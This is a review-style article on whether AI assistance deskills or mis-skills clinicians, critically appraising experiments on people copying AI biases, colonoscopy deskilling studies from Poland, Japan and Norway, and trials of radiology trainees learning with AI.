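Without feedback, people can also learn an AI's errors as if they were correct answers, which is mis-skilling. Vicente and Matute (2023) demonstrated this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using an invented disease and participants who were not clinicians. After passing a required practice test, participants judged whether patients had the disease by looking at squares of 2,500 dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark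 cells than light ones, and for the other half, it was positive if it had more light cells.

An invented AI then labelled the samples for some of the participants. It labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly but mislabelled the ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's labels got an average of 2.2 of these ten samples wrong, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone.

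The next two experiments tested what happened after the AI was switched off. The same researchers repeated the test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) and warned some participants that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The AI got the samples with 60% dark cells wrong, and the table gives the share of these samples that participants misclassified.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
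|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 participants | AI on, then off | 35% | 18% |
| | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 participants | AI on, then off | 37% | 33% |
| | AI off, then on | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, 243 participants | AI on, then off, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI on, then off, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the AI without a warning kept making its mistakes when they later worked alone, and made them several times as often as people who had not used it. Participants in the "AI off, then on" group first did the task correctly 40 times without the AI, but once it came on, they made as many errors as those who had used it from the start.

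Vicente and Matute think some participants had learned a new rule from the AI, and the results on ambiguous samples support this. The unaided phase included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the 197-person experiment, participants who had already used the AI classified 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 among those who had not yet used it. Participants may have stopped paying attention and needed time to start again, but inattention alone would not explain a consistent lean in one direction on samples they had never seen.

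In the 2026 experiment, 81% of the unwarned AI users reported noticing errors in the AI's recommendations. On average, they estimated that 19% of the recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, but they still copied the AI's errors on one particular kind of sample. A radiologist who knows that her software is 90% accurate could likewise copy its errors on a particular kind of image.

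Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the errors people carried over, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other in that phase either, which weakens the conclusion. An earlier experiment with 198 participants provides stronger evidence that the warning reduces these errors. After the AI was turned off, warned participants misclassified 13% to 14% of the affected samples, compared with 24% to 31% for unwarned participants. While the AI was on, the warning helped in that experiment but made little difference in the later one.

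Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people can drift towards an AI's bias even when they answer before seeing its output. Participants looked at 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI called about 65% of the sets sad, although only half of them were. Before they saw any of the AI's answers, participants called 49.9% of the sets sad. Their initial answers then shifted gradually, from 50.7% sad in the first block of trials with the AI to 61.4% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead, and knew they came from people, showed no such drift, but those answers were also much less biased than the AI's.

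In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of the dots in a moving cloud were going to the right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated the figure by about 25 points made their estimates more biased, by 2 points after 30 trials and by about 5 points in a follow-up with five times as many trials. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about the same size.

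This second experiment matters for radiology because participants answered before they saw the AI's output. Radiologists who read an image before seeing the AI's result can't be influenced by that result, but the AI's results on earlier cases may still influence their reading. If the AI is accurate, that influence could help them.

Glickman and Sharot measured these changes while participants were still using the AI, so those measurements do not show that the bias lasts. A third experiment tested people afterwards. Some participants had seen pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. These participants became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager, while those who had seen abstract patterns did not.

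### Would the same happen to clinicians?

None of these experiments tested radiologists. There is good reason to expect a few hundred wrong marks to affect senior radiologists less than the participants, because senior radiologists have learned from years of biopsies and follow-up scans. The 2026 tissue experiments took about 15 minutes, and the unaided phase came directly after the assisted one. Vicente and Matute's claim that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term" goes well beyond what they measured.

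But the lay participants also had a clear rule to follow, and those who worked alone misclassified only about 5% of the relevant samples. Radiologists often face images for which no such rule exists, and in the experiments the bias spread to ambiguous cases of this kind. Residents are probably more like the participants than senior radiologists are, because they have few confirmed diagnoses of their own to compare with the model's output.

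One clinician seems to have learned from a model without intending to. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. She reads ultrasounds of children with hydronephrosis, in which a blockage in the urinary tract can obstruct the kidney. She also oversaw a model that predicted how severe each case was. The model was in a silent trial, so it ran on real patients' images but did not inform their care. Over time, Rickard found that she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of these children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

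The research team attributes the change to her repeated exposure to the model. That may be right, but the team studied only one person, with no comparison, and three more years of experience could also have made her more confident about skipping scans. Fewer scans are an improvement only if the children who avoided them didn't need them. The team warns that such learning could worsen care if nobody monitors it, and suggests limiting how much clinicians see of a model while it is being tested.

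Rickard had learned to predict the model's output, h(x) in Bansal's notation. But to correct a model, a clinician needs to know f, the cases in which that output is wrong, and someone who can predict every output may simply have come to agree with the model.

*Tool and Tutor* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of learning in 336 second-year medical students at West China Hospital. All the students attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease, then watched a recorded 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For some students, the workshop's scans included an AI's outlines, measurements and probabilities of cancer; for others, they did not. Finally, each student judged, with or without the AI, whether the nodules on 30 CT scans were cancerous. Half of the nodules were cancerous.

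| AI in the workshop | AI in the test | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | 79% | 57% |
| Yes | No | 71% | 75% | 67% |
| No | Yes | 75% | 71% | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 83% | 79% |

The first two rows show what students had learned, because neither group had the AI during the test. The workshop with AI raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. It raised the main measure, which weights each answer by the student's confidence and runs from −300 to 300, by 20.7 points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 33.3). These students correctly identified more of the harmless nodules but missed slightly more of the cancers, so the gain may partly be because they became more reluctant to call a nodule cancerous. The annotations could also have helped just by showing students where to look and what to measure, which a lecturer could do without AI.

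He and colleagues write that training with AI supports long-term skill development, but did not test the students again later. Their result shows what students could do without the AI after one short workshop, not whether they kept that ability or what happens to a doctor who reads with AI every day.

Among the students who used the AI in the test, those who had seen it in the workshop do not appear to have learned where it fails. When its advice was wrong, they departed from it in 65.5% of cases, about as often as those who had not seen it in the workshop (66.7%). When its advice was right, they departed from it less often, in 15.5% of cases compared with 22.8%. He and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the students understood the AI better, since familiarity alone should have made them accept more of its wrong advice too. However, students who had learned where the AI fails should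 also have rejected more of its wrong advice. The workshop gave them little chance to learn this, because the AI made only one or two mistakes on the ten teaching cases if it was as accurate there as on the test.

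## Do experienced clinicians get worse when the AI is switched off?

No published study appears to have tested how well radiologists read unaided before they began using AI and again after months or years of using it, so claims that AI has or hasn't deskilled experienced radiologists currently rest on evidence about other people. Taib's team tested unaided reading only before the readers used the AI. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies in any specialty that included doctors' unassisted performance after exposure to AI, and found direct evidence in only one, a study of colonoscopy. The search was selective, and the nine studies the review appraises omit two other colonoscopy studies on the same question, so the search could have missed a radiology study too.

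### Why the evidence comes from colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while checking the bowel wall on a screen for polyps. These are small growths that the endoscopist can usually remove on the spot. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The AI analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp.

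The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of how well an endoscopist searches, is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI usually raises the rate while it is on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when using AI and 36.7% when not using it.

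Adenomas are also common enough for a fairly small study to detect a change. If doctors' detection rate fell by a fifth, from 28% to 22.4%, a study would need about 940 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 940 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance threshold. For the same proportional fall in breast screening, from 5 cancers found per 1,000 women to 4, it would need about 70,000 unaided mammograms in each period.

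Finally, several hospitals used the AI for only some procedures when they introduced it, so the same endoscopists kept producing unaided results while they got used to it.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late November and December 2021. The AI then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done in the three months or so before AI was introduced with those done without it, on AI-off days, in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

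| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. Ahmad, of University College London, called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*).

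The study's evidence for deskilling comes from comparing the first two rows of the table. That comparison is observational, so anything else that changed at the centres that winter could have affected it. Although the study took place inside a randomised trial called ACCEPT, which allocated patients to AI or no AI according to the date, that allocation only supports a comparison between the last two rows, which shows how much the AI helps while it is on.

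The last row doesn't fit well with a simple account of deskilling. Even with the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. They may have become so much less attentive that the AI could not make up for it. But detection would also have fallen both with and without the AI if the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

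Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from the table that if working with AI makes endoscopists worse without it, randomised trials comparing procedures done with and without AI will overstate its benefit, because the endoscopists' unaided results will be worse than normal. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists doing the unaided procedures in each trial had used AI before.

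### What else could have lowered the rate?

The most serious objection is that the two groups of patients may have differed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms barely changed the odds ratio, so these differences don't explain the fall. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of the first group and 40% of the second, and people from a waiting list may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

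In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the near-doubling of procedures could have left the doctors rushed or tired. That is possible, but the figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies and exclude the screening examinations that the centres had stopped doing, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

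Zhou points out that the study lacks data on withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the tube back. Shorter inspections could account for the lower rate. The endoscopists might have hurried because of the waiting list, but AI use would still be a cause if they hurried because they had got used to software that helped them look.

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) summarise the published criticism. They also emphasise that two other measures did not fall significantly, which they consider hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. One of these measures, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, is weak evidence against deskilling. It fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is almost the same relative fall as in the detection rate. The fall missed statistical significance because the number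 of adenomas varies so much between patients.

The endoscopists found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, in each period (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). The adenomas they missed may therefore have been mainly those less likely to become cancer. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval allows for a rise or fall of roughly half.

The result also depends on a small number of patients and doctors. If the detection rate had stayed at 28.4%, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. The five women among the 19 endoscopists accounted for about two-thirds of that 39-patient shortfall. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that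 this could be regression to the mean, in which a group that does unusually well in one period, partly by luck, tends to do less well in the next. This could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but it explains less well why detection fell at all four centres.

### Skill or attention?

Osmani also doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The study's design supports him, because these endoscopists had little time to get out of practice. They still did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, and had done all their colonoscopies without it until a few weeks earlier.

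Budzyń and colleagues suggest something closer to a change in attention. They think people who get used to relying on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. As support, they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when polyp-detection software was on. But the experiment does not show that the narrower search continues on days when the software is off.

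Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They call it "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus on other parts. An endoscopist who leaves some of the spotting to the AI might spend more effort exposing hidden areas of the bowel wall. If that had happened in Poland, though, detection with the AI on should have risen above its old level, since the endoscopists would have had the software's help and a better view. It was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% before. The Polish study did not measure how well they exposed the bowel wall.

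In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and say the field needs better clinical studies to determine whether the effect is real. Most others who have used their figures have been much less cautious.

### Two studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists for much longer, from January 2021 to December 2023, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). One Japanese centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics, leaving 2,356 with AI and 2,356 without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

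The researchers grouped the endoscopists by their detection rates before the AI was introduced. They tracked each group's detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether results are drifting above or below an expected level. Over the three years, unaided detection improved among endoscopists who started at 25% or more and did not change significantly among those who started lower.

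*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists and may even teach them something. It also notes that the work was done at one centre by a team that included developers of the AI system. It misreports the Polish study as finding that detection fell especially among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 endoscopists in that study were experienced.

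Okumura's result doesn't clearly show learning either. Endoscopists may improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI. A larger gain from practice or other efforts to raise quality could hide a small loss from relying on AI.

It is also unclear how alike the matched patients were. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists in Okumura's study had found more serious disease without AI. High-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, made up 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, and invasive cancers 1.8% and 0.7%. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial polyps.

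Okumura's team gives the underlying counts in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). Endoscopists found 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without AI, and 72 high-grade adenomas and 16 cancers with it. Since each group had 2,356 patients, the percentages can't be shares of patients. They are probably shares of all the lesions found. If so, the extra small polyps that the AI detected would make serious lesions look rarer. Per 100 patients, the rates of high-grade adenomas were almost the same, at 3.4 without AI and 3.1 with it. The cancer rates were 1.3 and 0.7, so a gap remains.

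The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across. Okumura's team argues that clinicians would not have needed the AI to find lesions that large, and attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. That is plausible, but it means the matching did not make the two groups fully alike. If the mix of patients in the rooms without AI also changed over the three years, that change could have affected the trend in unaided detection.

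Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to directly testing for lasting skill loss in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Across 5,013 procedures, the study measured how often the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

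| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while it was on, but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced group's rate looks higher at the end, but their patients were also older by then and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between the endoscopists, shows almost no change.

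Pedersen and colleagues saw neither upskilling nor deskilling, but their results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase.

The team also reports that three of the six experienced endoscopists "deskilled" and three "upskilled". Each person did too few procedures for these labels to mean much. One endoscopist went from finding polyps in 13 of 91 patients to 13 of 47, but their skill is unlikely to have nearly doubled.

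### Why the results might differ

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When endoscopists worked unaided | On AI-off days, between days with AI | In rooms without AI, while also using rooms with it | After the clinics had removed the AI |
| Length of follow-up | About three months after the AI arrived | Three years | On average, experienced endoscopists' last phase came about four months after their AI phase |
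| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection | Fell | Held steady or rose | No significant change |

Yuichi Mori is an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, and the Norwegian paper offers an explanation for their different results. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, and habits from those days may have carried over, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists no longer had AI at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed.

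This would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of ability, because an endoscopist who has slackened can start searching carefully again faster than one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like can relearn it. But Okumura's endoscopists also alternated between procedures with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall. Loss of attention could still be the explanation, but only if endoscopists slacken in the first few months and then adjust. Okumura's three-year trend might not show a brief early dip.

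The choice of outcome could also matter. The Norwegian study did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. AI helps most with polyps that small, and an endoscopist who relied on it would probably lose the most skill at finding them. The Polish endoscopists kept finding advanced adenomas at the same rate, so the adenomas they missed may have been mostly small. If so, the same decline could have happened in Norway without showing up in the results.

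The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have paid the AI little attention, in which case they would have had little reason to get worse without it. Their detection did not improve when the AI was on, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Zhou's hospital, at Stanford, tried the same product for three months, saw no improvement in detection and stopped using it.

The Polish and Norwegian results may also be compatible. The fall in the Polish study could have come from a change in patients, or the Norwegian study could have been too small to detect a moderate loss. Together, the three studies make a large and permanent loss of skill unlikely among endoscopists who continue to do some work unaided, but a smaller or temporary loss is still possible.

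All three studies tested doctors who had learned, or at least begun to learn, colonoscopy without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists who had trained with or without AI, and reported better results later among those who had trained with it. This comparison concerns how people acquire a skill, not whether they keep it.

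### When clinicians stop practising

In the colonoscopy studies, endoscopists kept doing the task themselves, with or without AI assistance. Other AI products draft the work, so clinicians may stop doing that part altogether. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied one such product during its first year of use in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. The software proposed a plan for how much radiation to deliver to the tumour and surrounding organs, and staff reviewed and adjusted the plan.

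The hospital system had five sites in North America. The 42 participants included 15 doctors, 12 medical physicists and 7 dosimetrists, who work out the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and 5 workshops, and watched staff work through cases aloud in 52 sessions. Planning became 15% faster, and the plans improved slightly.

After a few months, some participants began to worry about their judgement. A senior doctor said "My intuition is rusting" and that he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan. A dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand.

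These are self-reports. The researchers call the result "demonstrable deskilling", but they describe only one informal test, in which "a couple of" dosimetrists made a plan without the software during a workshop. They finished it, but it took longer than it used to. The paper gives no times from before the software arrived and no comparison with people who had not used it. Repeated workshops on the subject may also have encouraged participants to interpret ordinary difficulties as signs of decline. But people can lose a skill without noticing, so self-reports could also miss some of the loss.

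The study is still useful because it describes a more plausible route to deskilling than the Polish study does. A dosimetrist who starts every case from the software's plan gets less practice at making plans. The closest equivalent in radiology is probably the AI-drafted report, where the software does the writing and perhaps some of the interpretation. When the software only marks the image, the radiologist still has to read it.

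### From live video to stored images

In both colonoscopy and radiology, doctors search for something small and irregular among normal structures that look similar, and AI helps by marking a place on the screen. Both groups also seem to search less widely when the marks are on. Endoscopists' eyes travelled less, and the radiologists in Gommers's study looked at less of the breast. If a habit of searching narrowly can continue after the marks are switched off in one specialty, it could do so in the other.

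But an endoscopist also has to produce the image. They steer the camera, wash the bowel wall and look behind its folds, and neither the doctor nor the AI can detect a polyp that never comes into view. The adenoma detection rate therefore depends on camera handling and patience as well as perception. If the Polish endoscopists withdrew the camera faster or looked behind fewer folds, their rate would have fallen even if they were as good as ever at recognising an adenoma. A radiologist reading a mammogram starts with the whole image, so a decline from these causes would have no direct equivalent in mammography.

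Radiologists also have more chances than endoscopists to catch something they missed. A polyp may cross the screen in moments, and nobody normally examines the same stretch of bowel again. A radiologist can go back over a stored image, compare it with last year's and ask a colleague to look. In programmes with double reading, a second reader may find what the first one missed. These checks could protect patients from some effects of a radiologist's declining skill, but they would not stop the decline and could make it harder to notice.

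Endoscopists also see far more positive cases than screening radiologists do. They find an adenoma in about a quarter of patients, remove it and can learn from the pathologist whether they were right. A screening radiologist may see only about 30 cancers a year. With so few, she may have less chance to notice that her unaided reading has got worse, or to recover by practising. Experience with thousands of normal images might protect her, since she still sees them whether the AI is on or off.

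Because of these differences, the Polish figure of six percentage points can't be assumed to apply to radiologists, and the Norwegian result doesn't prove that their skills are safe. How a hospital uses the software may matter more than the type of image. Radiologists whose hospitals run AI on every examination get less unaided practice than the endoscopists in Poland or Japan did, so they could lose more skill if it fades through disuse. If the main problem is instead that people relax on days without AI because they expect its help on other days, it would mostly affect these radiologists when the software fails or after they move to a hospital without it.

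## Can residents learn to read images from an AI?

Experienced radiologists learned to read images before AI arrived, but a growing number of residents are learning with it. Researchers have measured how well trainees read with AI and, less often, how well they read afterwards without it. Only the unaided test shows whether they have learned anything, because a resident who copies all the AI's correct marks will score well with it on but no better than before once it is off.

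### Better results with the AI on

AI usually improves trainees' results while they use it. In *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, radiology residents found 77% of fractures with AI and 58% without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (Shaw, Henning and Webster, 2025) describes an experiment by Rudie and colleagues in which trainees reading MRI scans made the correct diagnosis in 55% of cases with AI and 30% without it.

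In Rudie's experiment, trainees improved with the AI's help and specialists did not. This doesn't show that the AI has educational value, although Shaw and colleagues conclude that it does. Trainees knew less, so they had more room to improve, and they would have shown the same gain if they had accepted the AI's diagnosis without learning anything from it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar result more cautiously in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*. Paediatric radiology trainees who used RADHawk, software that suggests relevant knowledge while they work on a case, reported each case 162 seconds faster than trainees without it and scored 14% higher on accuracy. But they still had the software when the researchers tested them, so Li's team warns against treating the improvement as retained learning.

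### Eight residents and 500 chest X-rays

A 2023 study is the clearest early test of whether the improvement lasts. Eight radiology residents looked for five abnormalities on 500 chest X-rays: air around the lung, fluid around the lung, filled air spaces, nodules, and masses in the centre of the chest. After they had read the first 150 unaided, the researchers split the residents into two groups with similar performance and experience. One group read the next 200 with detection software as a second reader, meaning that residents normally see its marks only after reading the image themselves. The other group read the same 200 without it. Both groups then read the last 150 unaided.

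| | Group that used the AI | Group that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the middle 200 X-rays | 53% | 43% |
| Specificity on the middle 200 | 94% | 90% |
| Sensitivity on the last 150, all unaided | 44% | 46% |
| Specificity on the last 150, all unaided | 90% | 90% |

The AI group's advantage disappeared once the software was off. On the last 150 X-rays, the AI group found 309 of 696 abnormalities and the other group found 317. Those counts are compatible with the AI group being anywhere from about 4 percentage points better to about 6 points worse, and the true range is wider because each group had only four residents. The experiment makes it unlikely that most of the ten-point gain carried over, but it could have missed a small amount of learning or harm. It also had no follow-up.

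The residents who never used the AI barely improved either. The median sensitivity of all eight residents was 43% at the start, and the group without AI reached only 46% after reading hundreds more X-rays. The result is therefore weak evidence against AI in particular. Residents may learn little from reading more images in such a short time if nobody tells them which of their answers were right.

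Medical students also failed to improve significantly in an experiment by Dao and colleagues, which Shaw and colleagues describe as well. The students used an AI for one test of chest X-rays and then took another without it. A comparison group without AI did not improve significantly either.

### How residents handled the AI's errors

*Upskilling or deskilling* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) looked separately at what residents did when the AI was wrong. Eight residents in Brescia, Italy, four in their first year and four in their third, scored 150 chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19. They rated each of six lung zones from 0 to 3, for a total severity score of 0 to 18. They read 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores always on the screen.

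When the residents could choose, they asked for the AI in 70% of cases. They made smaller errors in both conditions with AI. Agreement among them rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.813 with the scores always visible, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Savardi and colleagues call these effects upskilling, but did not test the residents unaided afterwards. Residents who all rely on the same model will tend to agree even if they haven't learned to score an X-ray.

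Five experienced radiologists had agreed that an error of up to 2 points in the total score was acceptable. When the AI's error was slightly larger, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with it. When the AI was wrong by more than 3 points, the third-year residents' errors levelled off and the first-year residents' errors shrank.

Savardi's team concludes that the residents were resilient to the AI's failures. This is a generous reading, because on the images with the largest AI errors, the residents' average error was above the acceptable limit, at 2.88 points with AI on request and 2.75 with it always visible. Each image also appeared in only one of the three conditions, so we can't tell how well the residents would have scored those images without the AI.

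The residents seem to have noticed when the model was badly wrong but followed it when it was moderately wrong. If trainees learn a model's mistakes, they are probably more likely to learn the plausible ones, so moderate errors may matter more for mis-skilling than obvious ones.

### Studies in which trainees did learn

A trial of breast ultrasound training had a more encouraging result. In *The application of computer-aided diagnosis in Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) taught 12 residents in Ningbo, China, to classify breast masses on the BI-RADS scale. After a day of teaching and a first test, every resident studied the same 100 cases for 20 hours over a month. Four studied alone using experts' descriptions, four used software that described and classified each mass, and four spent about three of the 20 hours going through the cases with an expert.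 All 12 also saw the pathology results.

| Average score out of 100 | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-study | 30 | 38 |
| Study with the software | 28 | 52 |
| Teaching by an expert | 32 | 54 |

The test had 50 cases, and residents scored two points for each one they classified as the experts had. Those who had studied with the software therefore got 26 right, compared with 19 for self-study and 27 for expert teaching. Lyu and colleagues imply, but do not state, that the residents took the second test without the software, and the results support this. Agreement with the experts was good for the software (kappa above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much lower for the residents who had studied with it (0.41). They should have done better if they had been copying its answers.

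The trial by Li's team had only four residents in each group, so its scores are too imprecise to support the team's conclusion that an AI training aid can approach the effectiveness of expert instruction. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points in favour of the expert to 9 in favour of the software. The researchers tested the residents only at the end of the month, so the trial can't show how long the improvement lasted.

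Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture*, tested 30 medical students in Taiwan on 100 pelvic X-rays. A week later, half the students read another 100 X-rays, each beside a copy on which the AI had highlighted any fracture it detected. Two weeks after the first test, all the students read 100 new X-rays unaided. Accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points among those who had used the AI and by 2.8 among the others, a significant difference (p = 0.042).

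The students who used the AI scored 75.7% before the session, 88.9% with the AI on and 84.9% a week later without it, so they kept about two-thirds of the improvement. But they had also practised on 100 more X-rays than the comparison group, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of practice. The two groups' final scores (84.9% and 78.7%) did not differ significantly. Cheng and colleagues did not test the students after that week.

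The largest of these trials, with the 336 medical students at West China Hospital, also found a small gain in reading images without AI, but it had no later follow-up.

In *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied 52 residents learning TI-RADS, a scale of suspicion for thyroid nodules on ultrasound. An AI sometimes classified the same nodule differently in different views. A teacher showed 26 residents these outputs and asked them to compare the views, explain the disagreement, choose the most representative view and justify their own classification. The same teacher gave the other 26 an ordinary 90-minute lesson on the same cases.

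| Average number correct out of 20, unaided | AI outputs as prompts | Ordinary lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Immediately afterwards | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Four weeks later | 12.5 | 11.7 |

Four weeks later, the difference was no longer significant (0.73 cases, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 1.55). By then, the residents who had seen the AI's outputs had lost about two-thirds of what they gained, so a test straight after a lesson can greatly overstate what residents retain. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit came from the whole course and not necessarily from the AI. Only one group practised comparing views and choosing between them, an exercise a teacher could organise without software.

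Residents may have trained for much longer in a multicentre trial by Chen and colleagues (2025), which Li and colleagues summarise. Over 18 months, residents who learned thyroid ultrasound with AI and residents who had specialty training both became more accurate than those who had conventional training. Li and colleagues don't say whether the residents took the tests without AI, so this may be another gain in assisted reading.

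### Learning from answers or from the AI?

In Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers with less than a year's experience of thyroid ultrasound improved after studying example images, and again when they used an AI. They first judged whether 120 nodules were benign or malignant. They then studied 3,000 other images labelled with the diagnosis, judged the same 120 nodules again, and judged them a third time with the AI.

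| Accuracy | Before study | After study | After study, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 readers | 68.0% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| 18 radiology residents | 69.9% | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| 8 readers from other departments | 63.9% | 64.4% | 72.8% |

The readers gained the first 3.2 points without the AI, by looking at labelled images for an average of four to five seconds each. Seeing the same test cases again may also have helped. They gained another 4.6 points with the AI on, but Lee and colleagues did not test them again after turning it off.

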